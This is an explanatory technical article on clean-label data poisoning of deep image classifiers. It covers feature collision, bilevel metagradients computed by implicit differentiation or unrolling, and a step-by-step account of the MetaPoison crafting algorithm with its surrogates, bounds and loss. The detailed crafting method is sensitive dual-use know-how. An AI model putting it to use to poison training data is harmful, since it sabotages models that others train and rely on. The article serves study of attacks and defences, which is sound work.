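# Learned data poisoning of deep image classifiers: bilevel optimisation with a surrogate model

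## What an attacker who can only change training images can do

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker has no access to the model, its code or the machine it runs on. They alter part of the training data, someone else trains a model on it, and the finished model misbehaves in the way the attacker planned. An altered image can be a photograph of a dog, still labelled "dog", with pixel changes too small to notice. In learned data poisoning, the attacker computes these changes by simulating the training on their own network and adjusting the images until that network misbehaves.

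An attacker can get such images into a dataset without breaking into a system. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that an outsider can put pictures on the web and wait for a harvesting bot to collect them. Some large datasets also list images by web address, so whoever buys an expired domain on the list can choose which images it serves. Han, Atefi and colleagues recount in *SAGE* (2026) that Carlini and colleagues showed an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the dataset LAION-400M in this way, or about 40,000 of its 400 million images.

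### How an image classifier learns

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as bird or dog. Its answer is the class with the highest probability. Deep image classifiers are neural networks with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers that each feed into the next. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how poor the network's answers are. The usual loss for one image is cross-entropy, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct label. This loss is about 0.01 when *p* = 0.99 and about 4.6 when *p* = 0.01.

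Training from scratch starts from random weights. At each step the computer draws a small random group of training images, a minibatch, and works out the gradient of their average loss: how fast the loss would rise if each weight rose a little. It then moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

Here θ is the set of all the weights, *L* is the loss on the minibatch, and α is the learning rate, which sets the step size. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent, and one pass through the whole training set is called an epoch.

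Much of the research on poisoning image classifiers uses CIFAR-10, a small public dataset. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes it as 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in colour, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes of equal size: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. In *MetaPoison*, which introduced one of the main learned attacks, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) trained networks on it for 200 epochs with minibatches of 125 images. That makes 400 steps an epoch and 80,000 in all, and each image is used in only 200 of them. The attacker can influence the weights only through the poisons, which are the training examples the attacker has changed. If 500 of the images are poisons, an average minibatch contains a little more than one of them and about 124 clean images.

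What a poison can do depends heavily on whether the victim trains a network from random weights or fine-tunes an existing one. In fine-tuning, the other common case described in *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), the victim downloads a network already trained on other data and adapts it to a new task, often by retraining just the last layer.

### Poisoning, evasion and backdoors

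In the best-known attack on image classifiers, the evasion attack, the attacker adds a small perturbation to a picture that a trained model is about to classify. The attacker must therefore control the model's input. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes cases where the attacker lacks that control. One is a face-recognition gate watched by a guard. Another is a spam filter, where a retailer who wants a competitor's email marked as spam cannot edit that email.

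In a backdoor attack, the attacker alters both training images and the images the trained network later classifies. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), for example, the experimenters stamped a white square of 3 by 3 pixels into the bottom-right corner of 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images and changed the label of each stamped image to class 0. The aim is to make the network associate the square with class 0, so that an attacker can later get that answer by stamping the square on any picture. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks that backdoors are the only kind in the literature that needs control over both training and test data. The attacks described below need no trigger, so the attacker changes only training images.

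Most of these attacks also leave the labels unchanged, because labels often come from someone else, such as a human annotator or an antivirus program. Under this clean-label condition, each poison must still look correctly labelled. An attacker who could set labels would hardly need optimisation, since they could add the target image to the training set under the wrong label and let the network memorise it. Human inspection is a weak safeguard against clean-label poisons. Han and colleagues cite a test in which 48 professional annotators examined the output of 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisons that had altered pixels and intact labels.

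To keep poisons inconspicuous, researchers limit how much any pixel value can change. This limit is called the perturbation bound, written ε (epsilon). It is usually 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, so a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. Papers that rescale pixels to between 0 and 1 write the same bound as 8/255. The bound is only a rough guide to what people will notice, since the same change is easier to see on a clear sky than on fur. The poison budget is the fraction of the training set that the attacker may change. *Witches' Brew* (2020) reports results on a shared benchmark that sets ε to 8 and the poison budget to 1% for networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10.

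The attacker usually doesn't have the victim model, which is the network that somebody else trains on the poisoned data. It may not exist yet when the attacker starts work. So the attacker trains or borrows a surrogate model, computes the poisons on it, and hopes that their effect transfers to the victim. According to Cinà and colleagues, most poisoning attacks made without inside knowledge of the victim rely on a surrogate.

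### Three goals

**Misclassifying one chosen image.** In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a single test image, which they will not alter, and a wrong label for it. Huang and colleagues chose birds from the CIFAR-10 test set and wanted the victim network to label them as dogs. They perturbed 500 training images of dogs, which made up 1% of the dataset and 10% of its dogs. For each of ten target birds, they trained six victims from different random starts. With ResNet20, a 20-layer network, the attack success rate was 72%. This is the share of attempts in which the target receives the attacker's chosen label, not just any wrong label. The average hides large differences between targets, some of which are far easier to attack than others. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) examines this variation.

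The victim model classifies everything except the target image about as before, so its owner sees normal accuracy and has no obvious reason to look further. This is possible because large networks can memorise odd examples without getting noticeably worse on ordinary ones, as Zhao, Zhu and colleagues note in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025). An attacker might use this to make a face-recognition system take one person for another, or to get one malicious file past a malware detector. Huang and colleagues also suggest a defensive use, in which copyright holders poison their own pictures and then show a suspect model the secret target image. If the model gave the planned wrong answer, that would be evidence that its maker had trained on the pictures.

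An **accuracy-degrading attack** tries to make the victim worse on all test images while changing few training images. The natural motive is sabotage. NIST traces the earliest known poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and describes a later attack that made spam filters useless by causing them to flag too much legitimate mail. Deep networks have been harder to damage because most of the training data is clean and keeps moving the weights back towards good answers. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports the clearest success, in which poisoning 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images (2.5%) lowered test accuracy from 92.4% to 78%. However, this attack was less constrained, since it could set pixels to any valid value instead of making only small changes, and it also optimised the poisons' labels. The model's owner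 would also notice it more easily, because any routine accuracy check would show a 14-point drop.

An attacker can also make a dataset useless for training, and this attacker may be the rightful owner of the pictures. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) started from the case of someone who posts a selfie and does not want a company to train on it. They added noise within the 8/255 bound to every training image in CIFAR-10, with a different pattern for each image. A ResNet-18 reached 94.77% test accuracy when trained on clean data but 19.93% when trained on the perturbed set, where guessing would give 10%. Images perturbed in this way are called unlearnable examples. Goldblum and colleagues mention that social media firms could perturb their users' images before publishing them, to stop competitors from training on them.

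The headline figure somewhat overstates how well poisoning would protect selfies, since a person who posts photographs controls only their own pictures, not the rest of the dataset. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of owner-side protection, stress that the owner must fix the perturbation when posting, while whoever collects the picture can later compress it, clean it or change the training method. They found that researchers had tested most such protections against opponents who adapt little or not at all. Fawkes, a related tool, perturbs face photographs so that a recognition system cannot match them to clean ones, but Goldblum and colleagues report that it later proved ineffective against real-world systems.

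### Feature collision, the method designed by hand

In the targeted attack on CIFAR-10, the attacker has 1,536,000 numbers to choose, because each of the 500 poisons is a 32 by 32 colour image with three values per pixel, or 3,072 values. Under a bound of 8, each number can take up to 17 whole-number values. To find out how good one choice of numbers is, the attacker has to train a network on it. Working out which way to change each number by testing them one at a time would take about 1.5 million training runs. The attacker can instead calculate these directions with a gradient that runs back through training, but this is also hard for deep networks, and for some years researchers used a shortcut.

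The shortcut is feature collision, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced. It treats the network as two parts. All the layers except the last form a feature extractor, *f*, which turns an image into a list of numbers, its features. The last layer then separates the classes by drawing a flat boundary through the space of those features. Suppose the attacker wants a particular fish, the target *t*, to come out as a dog. They take an ordinary picture of a dog, the base *b*, and compute a poison *p*:

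$$p = \arg\min_x \; \lVert f(x) - f(t) \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert x - b \rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the poison towards the fish in feature space. The second, weighted by β, keeps its pixels close to the dog's. The algorithm starts at the base image *b* and alternates between a gradient step that shrinks the first term and a step back towards *b*. The result looks like a dog to an annotator, who labels it "dog", but its features nearly match the fish's. When the victim retrains the last layer, the decision boundary must shift to put the poison on the dog side, and the nearby fish ends up on that side too.

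The formula does not include training. Instead, it relies on the attacker's guess about how the boundary will respond. When the feature extractor stays fixed, this guess is very accurate. Shafahi and colleagues froze every layer but the last of InceptionV3, a network pretrained on the large image collection ImageNet, and retrained that layer to tell dogs from fish. They ran the attack 1,099 times, each time with a different target and a single poison, and it succeeded every time. Overall accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points on average, and the boundary turned by 23 degrees. The task favoured the attacker because the last layer had 2,048 weights to fit only 1,801 training images, so it could accommodate any poison. Shafahi and colleagues warn against expecting a 100% success rate in general.

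The feature collision fails once the other layers can also change. The same researchers retrained every layer of a small CIFAR-10 network with one poisoned frog image, meant to make the network classify a particular airplane as a frog. The decision boundary hardly moved. Instead, the early layers changed so that the poison's features were again close to those of other frogs, while the airplane's features remained close to those of other airplanes. The collision had depended on flaws in those early layers, and training on the correctly labelled poison fixed them.

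Poison Frogs recovered some of the effect by using about 50 poisons per target and blending a copy of the target into each at 30% opacity. The attack succeeded about 60% of the time when the target was a bird and the poisons were dogs. The paper calls this setting "end-to-end training", which can mislead because the network began from pretrained weights that the attacker knew, and the victim trained it for only ten more epochs at a very low learning rate. Blending at 30% opacity can change a pixel value by as much as 76 out of 255, far more than a bound of 8 allows.

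Later versions tried to handle victims whose feature extractor the attacker does not know. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) computes the poisons against several pretrained networks at once and arranges them around the target in feature space, in the hope that the whole enclosed region will get the poisons' label. This still assumes that the victim's features will resemble those of existing networks. A network trained from scratch starts with random weights and forms its features while training on the poisons, so the attacker has no fixed feature space in which to place them near the target. When Huang and colleagues tried feature-collision poisons on such networks for *MetaPoison*, with dogs as poisons and birds as targets, the success rate was 0% at every budget. They were promoting a rival method, but they are unlikely to have misunderstood the old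 one, since two of them, W. Ronny Huang and Tom Goldstein, had helped to invent it.

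## The two-level optimisation problem and the gradient through training

Feature collision does not include training in its calculation. To include it, the attacker has to solve a bilevel problem, which is one optimisation problem that contains another. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the pixel changes. The inner problem is the victim's training, which produces a set of weights that depends on those changes.

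Let δ stand for all the changes to the poisons, and Δ for the set of changes that the perturbation bound and the poison budget allow. *L*(θ, δ) is the training loss of the weights θ on the poisoned dataset. *A*(θ) is the adversarial loss, which is low when a network with weights θ behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker's problem is then

$$\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \; A\big(\hat\theta(\delta)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \hat\theta(\delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; L(\theta, \delta)$$

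The attacker looks for the allowed changes that give the trained network the lowest adversarial loss. The hat on θ marks the weights that training produces.

Each of the three goals fits this form with its own *A* or Δ. In a targeted attack, *A* is the cross-entropy loss on the target image, computed with the attacker's chosen label. In an accuracy-degrading attack, *A* is minus the average loss on the attacker's held-out clean images, so the attacker lowers *A* by raising the victim's loss on them. Making unlearnable examples can use the same *A* but a larger Δ that covers every training image.

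The problem describes a game in which the attacker moves first and the victim responds by training a model. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. The victim always trains to lower the training loss, so the attacker can work out the response to any move before making it. The victim is an unusual player because it does not know about the attack.

Bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, as Mei and Zhu (2015) note in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, so nobody expects a fast method that solves all of them. Attackers settle for gradient descent on the poisons. They start from ordinary images and repeatedly move every pixel a little in the direction that lowers *A*. The direction comes from the metagradient, the gradient of the attacker's objective with respect to the training data, taken through training. By the chain rule,

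$$\nabla_\delta A = \left(\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\delta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\theta A$$

One ordinary backward pass through the trained network gives the gradient of *A* with respect to the weights. The derivative dθ̂/dδ is harder to compute because it describes how far each trained weight would move if each poison pixel changed slightly. ResNet20 has about 270,000 weights, and the 500 poisons in the bird-to-dog attack have 1,536,000 pixel values, so the full table of derivatives would have about 400 billion entries. There are two ways to compute the product of the gradient and dθ̂/dδ without filling in this table.

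### Implicit differentiation

Implicit differentiation uses only the end point of training. At a minimum, the gradient of the training loss is zero. If a pixel changes slightly, the minimum moves to wherever the gradient is zero again. Differentiating the condition ∇L = 0 with respect to δ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\delta} + M = 0, \qquad H = \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta^2}, \quad M = \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta\,\partial\delta}$$

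*H* is the Hessian, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. *M*, the mixed derivative, describes how the gradient changes as the pixels change. Solving for dθ̂/dδ and putting it into the chain rule gives the metagradient, written here as a row:

$$\frac{dA}{d\delta} = -\,(\nabla_\theta A)^{\top} H^{-1} M$$

*M* measures how a pixel change alters the gradient of the training loss with respect to the weights. The inverse Hessian converts that into a change in the weights, which is larger where the loss surface is flat and smaller where it is sharply curved. The gradient of *A* converts the weight change into a gain or loss for the attacker. The formula has a minus sign because training moves weights against the gradient. The March 2025 version of *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* omits the minus sign, so an attacker who copied its formula would make the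 poisons worse at every step. The paper's own attacks are unaffected because they use a different method.

For a model with *p* weights, computing and inverting *H* takes time proportional to *p*³ and memory proportional to *p*². *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to avoid this by solving the linear system *Hv* = ∇A for the vector *v* by successive approximation, which requires only products of *H* with a vector. Each product can be approximated by computing the gradient before and after a small step in the weights along the vector, then dividing the difference by the step size. This avoids storing *H*, but the formula still assumes that training has reached a minimum, where the training gradient is zero. If training stops early, the result can be wrong.

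### Unrolling

Unrolling follows the steps of training instead. Suppose that each step is θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α∇L(θₜ, δ), as in the previous section. Differentiating it gives a rule for how the influence of the poisons builds up:

$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{d\delta} = (I - \alpha H_t)\,\frac{d\theta_t}{d\delta} - \alpha M_t$$

The starting weights do not depend on the poisons, so the derivative of the weights with respect to the poisons starts at zero. Each training step multiplies this derivative by (I − αHₜ) and then adds −αMₜ, the poisons' new influence at that step. If training converges to a minimum, the derivative stops changing, and setting it equal before and after a step gives −H⁻¹M, the same result as implicit differentiation.

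Software usually runs this calculation backwards. It starts with the gradient of *A* at the final weights, carries that single vector back through training, and adds up each step's contribution to the metagradient. This takes far less computation than going forwards, where the computation grows in proportion to the number of poison pixels. However, it needs the weights from every training step, in reverse order, whereas the forward calculation doesn't have to store old weights.

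An attacker who lacks the resources to unroll the whole training run may unroll only a few steps. This truncation biases the gradient, and a model with two weights is enough to show the effect.

### A worked example

Let the two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, share a clean data point *a* and a poison *z*, both single numbers. The training loss is the sum over the two weights of

$$\frac{h}{2}\left[(w-a)^2 + (w-z)^2\right]$$

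with *h* = 1 for *w*₁ and *h* = 0.1 for *w*₂. The clean point pulls each weight towards *a* and the poison pulls it towards *z*. Both pulls are ten times weaker on *w*₂, so training changes it more slowly.

The gradient for one weight is *h*(2*w* − *a* − *z*). It is zero at *w* = (*a* + *z*)/2, so the exact derivative d*w*/d*z* is 0.5 for both weights. The implicit formula gives the same result, since the second derivative in *w* is 2*h*, the mixed derivative is −*h*, and −(−*h*)/(2*h*) = 0.5. The strength *h* cancels because a weight with a small *h* still reaches (*a* + *z*)/2 if training goes on long enough.

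Now unroll from a fixed start with a learning rate of 0.1. The rule for the derivative becomes

$$\frac{dw_{t+1}}{dz} = (1 - 0.2h)\,\frac{dw_t}{dz} + 0.1h$$

The derivative for *w*₁ is 0.1 after one step and 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.18 after two, while for *w*₂ it is 0.01 after one step and 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.0198 after two. After *T* steps the derivative is 0.5 × [1 − (1 − 0.2*h*)ᵀ].

| Steps unrolled | d*w*₁/d*z* (*h* = 1) | d*w*₂/d*z* (*h* = 0.1) |
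|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.180 | 0.0198 |
| 20 | 0.494 | 0.166 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.434 |
| At the minimum | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Unrolling two training steps captures 36% of the poison's effect on *w*₁ but only 4% of its effect on *w*₂. Because these fractions differ, the estimated gradient can point the wrong way. If they were equal, the attacker could compensate by taking bigger steps in *z*. Suppose the attacker wants to minimise *A* = *w*₁ − 2*w*₂. The exact derivative of *A* with respect to *z* is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the attacker should raise *z*. The two-step estimate is 0.18 − 0.0396 = +0.14, so an attacker who followed it would lower *z*. The sign stays wrong until the attacker unrolls 35 steps.

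A short look-ahead therefore neglects the directions that training changes slowly. How much this matters depends on how long the victim trains. If the victim also stopped after 20 steps, the 20-step derivative would be exactly right and the implicit formula would overstate the effect on *w*₂ by a factor of three. But victims who train from scratch take tens of thousands of steps, which is long enough for the slow directions to matter.

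### From support vector machines to neural networks

Researchers first used these gradients on much simpler models. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, applied implicit differentiation to the support vector machine, which separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin, allowing for some violations. Only the training points on the margin or on the wrong side of it affect the result. When a poison moves slightly, the solution adjusts so that the conditions for a minimum still hold, and a small linear system gives the adjustment. This works only while no training point joins or leaves either group, so the attack moves the poison by a small fixed step and refits the machine each time.

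They tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images, with 100 training images per run. They copied a digit from one class, gave it the other class's label and adjusted its pixels. In the runs they show in detail, this single poison raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, much more than the false label alone did. The change to the image was easy to see, with a 7 labelled "1" losing its slanted foot and looking more like a 1. Over repeated random draws, error grew steadily with the number of poisons but varied a lot, as expected with so few images. They also assumed that the attacker knew the victim's training set, so the result is closer to a worst case than to a likely attack.

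Mei and Zhu extended the approach to any model that has a convex training loss, meaning one without separate valleys, and meets some technical conditions. To the attacker's objective, they added a term for the effort of changing the data. In one experiment, they altered a wine dataset so that a support vector machine would treat alcohol as almost the only sign of quality. The optimised attack took an effort of 370 on their scale, against 515 for a simple rule that moved each wine to the nearest suitable point. In another experiment, they aimed to make a spam filter ignore the word "credit", and the efforts were 232 and 390 respectively.

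Their clearest mathematical example uses the number of days each year that Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen. A straight line fitted to the records from 1900 to 2000 slopes down by 0.1 days a year, and the attacker wants to hide this warming trend. The best attack spreads small changes over many years if effort is measured as the sum of the squared changes, but changes a single year by a large amount if effort is the sum of their absolute sizes. Both attacks have exact formulas. For image poisons, a bound on the change to each pixel is another way to measure effort, and it also shapes the attack.

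Implicit differentiation did not suit neural networks because their training rarely reaches an exact minimum, so Muñoz-González and colleagues turned to unrolling in 2017. To avoid storing the weights from every step, they ran gradient descent in reverse and recomputed the earlier weights. Others had developed this technique, called back-gradient optimisation, for tuning training settings. Muñoz-González and colleagues also cut training short, to between 60 and 200 steps for the smaller models.

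The reversal is approximate because the published algorithm uses the gradient at the later point. In the worked example, a forward step multiplies the distance between *w*₁ and its minimum by 0.8. Undoing that step exactly requires multiplying by 1.25, but the algorithm would multiply by 1.2. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* counts ordinary gradient descent as non-reversible in practice, partly because of rounding errors.

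The attack still worked on small models. Muñoz-González and colleagues trained spam filters on 100 emails and added up to 20 poisons with flipped labels. When the attacker controlled 15% of the training data, the error rate rose to as much as 30% for two linear classifiers and 25% for a neural network with ten hidden neurons. On a dataset of ransomware and harmless programs, the small network seemed as vulnerable as the linear models. A linear classifier for all ten MNIST digits made nearly twice as many errors when less than 6% of its training data were poisons. A more selective attack, meant to make the classifier classify 8s as 3s, raised the error rate on 8s from about 20% to 50% with poisons making up less than 4% of the training data.

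Adding ten poisons to 1,000 training images of the digits 1, 5 and 6 raised the error rate of a convolutional network with more than 450,000 weights slightly but not significantly. Under the same conditions, the error of a linear classifier rose from 2% to 4.3%. Poisons computed on the linear classifier had no effect on the convolutional network either, which was early evidence that the surrogate should be chosen carefully.

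Muñoz-González and colleagues suggested that deep networks might be more resilient to poisoning, but they called their test a proof of concept. The test could not show whether the network was robust or the optimiser was poor. They used few poisons, and a gradient through a shortened training run may have missed more effective ones. The 14-point drop on CIFAR-10 described earlier makes a poor optimiser the more likely explanation, although that attack worked under looser limits.

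### What can be solved exactly

Even for simple models, finding a good attack is much easier than proving that no better one exists. Logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the inputs through an S-shaped curve to get a probability, is one of the easiest classifiers to analyse. With a penalty on large weights, its training loss has exactly one minimum, so the condition that the gradient of this loss is zero can replace the inner problem. The result is an equivalent problem with only one level.

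The resulting problem is still hard because it contains the S-shaped curve and products of unknowns. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (November 2026) rewrote it in an equivalent form where only the products remain difficult. They then used a solver that bounds the greatest possible damage from both sides. Each attack it finds gives a lower bound, and a separate calculation gives an upper bound. If the two bounds meet, the best attack found is optimal.

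None of the 128 one-hour runs, which covered eight datasets, four poison budgets and four versions of the method, proved an attack optimal. The upper bounds were between 4.2% and 78.3% above the best attack found with the new formulation, compared with up to 227% with the direct one. Even on the smallest dataset, which covered types of glass found in forensic work and had 64 training examples with nine measurements each, the gap was 9% with only three poisons. Moreira Costa and colleagues report that earlier researchers proved optimality for ridge regression, a related linear model, only on toy examples.

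Attackers don't need the proof. Moreira Costa and colleagues also ran an ordinary local optimiser from five random starting points, which took less than a second on seven of the eight datasets. On the banknote dataset, it cut accuracy in telling real notes from forgeries by 29 percentage points at the largest budget, 20%. On the spam dataset, a 5% budget cut accuracy by 26 points. Raising the budget to 20% increased the loss the attacker was maximising from about 908 to 998 but hardly reduced accuracy further, because making a wrong answer more confident raises the loss without adding an error. The ceilings are more useful to defenders, who want to know the worst case, but they limit the loss on clean training data, not the number of mistakes on new data.

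### Why deep networks defeat an exact solution

A deep network's training loss has many minima, so θ̂(δ) is not one set of weights. Some minima differ only by swapping neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, which doesn't change the network's behaviour or *A*. But two networks can also fit the poisoned data equally well and give different outputs for the target image, in which case *A* has no single value for a given set of poisons.

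Even when the training loss has no separate valleys, the inner problem may have several solutions. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (Solla and Royset, 2026) points out that the attacker's objective can then jump as the data change smoothly. The "optimistic" convention in the title resolves ties in favour of whoever solves the outer problem, but a real victim's training need not favour the attacker. The paper's method adds small terms that make the solution unique, then gradually shrinks them. The paper tests it on a linear regression with 100 training examples, where the attacker can alter only the values to be predicted, by roughly 3% of their total squared size. The validation error about doubled, from 8.48 to between 16 and 17, while a search over 2,000 random changes reached 11.3. For deep networks, whose loss does have separate valleys, implicit differentiation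 is no longer guaranteed to be correct.

The size of the Hessian is another obstacle. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so its Hessian has over 120 trillion entries and would fill roughly 500 terabytes. The method that needs only products with *H* avoids storing it, but assumes that the loss surface curves upwards in every direction. A deep network usually stops training at a point where some directions are flat or curve downwards.

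Unrolling doesn't require training to reach a minimum, but it takes a lot of memory. Saving the weights of a ResNet-18 at each of 80,000 steps would take about 3.6 terabytes. Applying automatic differentiation directly to the whole run also stores the intermediate results of every operation, which takes terabytes even for a toy MNIST model, according to *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*.

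Gradients through long training runs can also blow up. Backpropagating through training multiplies the gradient by (I − αHₜ) once per step. In the worked example those factors were 0.8 and 0.98, so old influences faded. Where the loss surface curves downwards, the factor is greater than 1. A factor of 1.01 applied 10,000 times produces a number too large for standard 32-bit arithmetic. The same paper found that metagradients through standard training routines were often infinite, and the finite ones were of little use for optimisation.

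Finally, the attacker does not know which training run to differentiate. The victim's starting weights and the order of the minibatches are random, and both affect where training ends. Even a perfect metagradient describes one run of the surrogate, and the best poisons for that run may do little in another. What the attacker really wants is a low adversarial loss on average:

$$\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[ A\big(\theta_T(\delta, \xi)\big) \right]$$

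Here ξ stands for all the randomness in training, and θ_T for the victim's weights after the last training step. Attackers can only estimate this average from their own surrogate runs, and each run adds computation. MetaPoison reduces the computation by differentiating through only two training steps on many surrogates, while later work differentiates through the whole run after changing the training routine to keep the gradient stable. Other methods don't differentiate through training at all, and researchers disagree about how much less effective this makes them.

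## MetaPoison: looking a few training steps ahead across many surrogate networks

MetaPoison, by Huang and colleagues, was the first clean-label attack to work on deep networks that the victim trains from scratch. Muñoz-González and colleagues had already differentiated through a shortened training run, but their poisons barely affected a convolutional network. MetaPoison looks ahead far fewer training steps, only two, but repeats this from many points in the training of many surrogate networks.

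### The algorithm

The attacker keeps 24 surrogates, each with its own random starting weights and each at a different stage of training. One is untrained, one has trained for a single epoch, and so on up to 23 epochs. The attacker then updates the poisons 60 times. Each update, called a crafting step, works as follows:

1. For each surrogate, the attacker copies the current weights and trains the copy for two steps on minibatches that include poisons.
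2. They run the target image through the copy and compute the adversarial loss, which is high if the copy is far from giving the chosen wrong label.
3. They differentiate this loss back through the two training steps to the poison pixels, and average the result over the 24 surrogates.
4. They change the pixels in the direction that lowers the average loss, then cut back any change that exceeds the bounds.
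5. They throw the copies away and train the surrogates themselves for one epoch on clean images.
6. When a surrogate reaches the end of its 24-epoch run, they give it new random weights and start it again.

In the notation of the previous section, the look-ahead from a surrogate with weights θ₀ is

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \alpha \nabla_\theta L(\theta_0, \delta), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \alpha \nabla_\theta L(\theta_1, \delta)$$

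and the update to the poisons is

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\Delta\!\left[\, \delta - \frac{\beta}{24} \sum_{m=1}^{24} \nabla_\delta A\big(\theta_2^{(m)}\big) \right]$$

Here *m* indexes the surrogates, β is the step size for the pixels, and Π is the projection that brings every change back within its bound. In practice, Huang and colleagues used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each pixel.

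The formulas don't account for minibatches. With 500 poisons, more than a quarter of the minibatches contain none, and the rest contain different ones. So in each crafting step, the attacker goes through the whole training set once per surrogate. Whenever a minibatch contains a poison, they look ahead from that point and store the gradient for that poison. They change the pixels only after storing gradients for every poison.

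The surrogates train on clean images, so every look-ahead starts from a network that no poison has influenced, even though the victim will train on poisoned images. In an earlier version of the paper, Huang and colleagues say they also tried training the surrogates on the poisons but found that clean training worked better.

The surrogates also cover only the first 24 of the victim's 200 epochs, so the attacker never computes a gradient on a network from later in training. But about one surrogate restarts at each crafting step, so over the 60 steps the attacker optimises the poisons against networks from roughly 80 different random initialisations.

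### The loss and the bounds

For the adversarial loss, MetaPoison uses a formula that Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), developed for evasion attacks. It works with the scores that a network computes for each class just before it converts them to probabilities. If *Z*ᵢ is the target image's score for class *i* and *y* is the attacker's chosen label, the loss is

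$$A = \max\Big( \max_{i \neq y} Z_i - Z_y,\; -\kappa \Big)$$

The loss is the highest score among the other classes minus the score for the chosen label. If a target bird scores 7 for "bird" and 3 for "dog", with all other classes lower, the loss for the label "dog" is 4. If training on the poisons changes the scores to 4 and 9, the loss falls to −5. A negative loss means the attack has succeeded. The attacker stops trying to lower the loss once it reaches −κ, where κ is a constant.

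Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives and found that this kind of score gap let them fool networks with smaller changes than cross-entropy did. Changes to MNIST digits averaged 3.47 in size with the score gap and 4.35 with cross-entropy. They attributed this to the difficulty of balancing cross-entropy against a penalty on the size of the change, but MetaPoison has no such penalty because it cuts changes back to the bound. The earlier version of MetaPoison used cross-entropy and also fooled its victims, though with a pixel bound of 16, so the method doesn't depend on this choice of loss.

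The final version allows two kinds of change to each poison. One is the usual change to individual pixel values, of up to 8. The other is a recolouring function, which shifts every pixel of a given colour in the same way, by up to 0.04 in the LUV colour space. Huang and colleagues set this limit below the 0.06 used in the work that introduced the function.

MetaPoison recolours images in addition to perturbing pixels within the bound of 8, so its results are not directly comparable with those of attacks that use the pixel bound alone. The from-scratch success rates, including the 72% given earlier for ResNet20, rely on both kinds of change. The recolouring can also be easy to see. Zheng and Li's *First-Order Efficient General-Purpose Clean-Label Data Poisoning* (2021) shows a MetaPoison image of a dog that has turned green, and its own attack halves the colour limit to 0.02.

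Smaller changes can still work. When Huang and colleagues lowered the limits to 2 for pixels and 0.02 for colour in a test on one target bird, some victim networks still labelled the bird as a dog.

### Why one surrogate is not enough

Poisons made for one training run may do little in another. An attacker who keeps optimising against one network finds pixel patterns that exploit its peculiarities. If the network trains alongside the poisons, they also become fitted to its latest weights and lose their effect on networks at the beginning of training. The victim trains from scratch, so the poisons have to work at that stage too.

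Averaging over many surrogates reduces this overfitting. A pixel change that helps the attacker on most networks gets a large average gradient, while the gradients for changes that help on some networks and hurt on others largely cancel out. Huang and colleagues found that poisons made with one surrogate were ineffective, and that success rose as they added more, levelling off at around 24.

The evidence for re-initialisation is weaker. Poisons made with fresh random weights at each restart succeeded in 60% of victims, compared with 51% when each surrogate restarted from its original weights. Huang and colleagues call this difference modest but significant. But if each figure comes from 100 victims, as their description suggests, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so the 9-point gap could easily be due to chance.

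MetaPoison also tested several look-ahead lengths. One step was too few, two to nine steps gave about the same success, and twelve did slightly better. The paper settled on two steps because that took the least computation of the lengths that worked well.

This is surprising because, as the previous section described, truncation bias could make a two-step gradient point the wrong way. A peer reviewer of Huang and colleagues' paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, asked why it happened, since a longer look-ahead should approximate the true gradient better. Another reviewer suggested that the short look-ahead and the randomisation might together produce poisons that generalise better than a full solution would. This is plausible because even an exact gradient is specific to one training run. But Huang and colleagues didn't test it in the paper, and a flat success rate between two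 and nine steps doesn't show what would happen at 80,000 steps.

In the code, according to Zheng and Li, the second step treats the poison pixels as fixed, so the pixels influence the result only through the first step. The second step then acts as a small test of whether the first step's effect on the target survives further training. This may be why two steps work better than one, although the paper has no experiment that isolates this factor.

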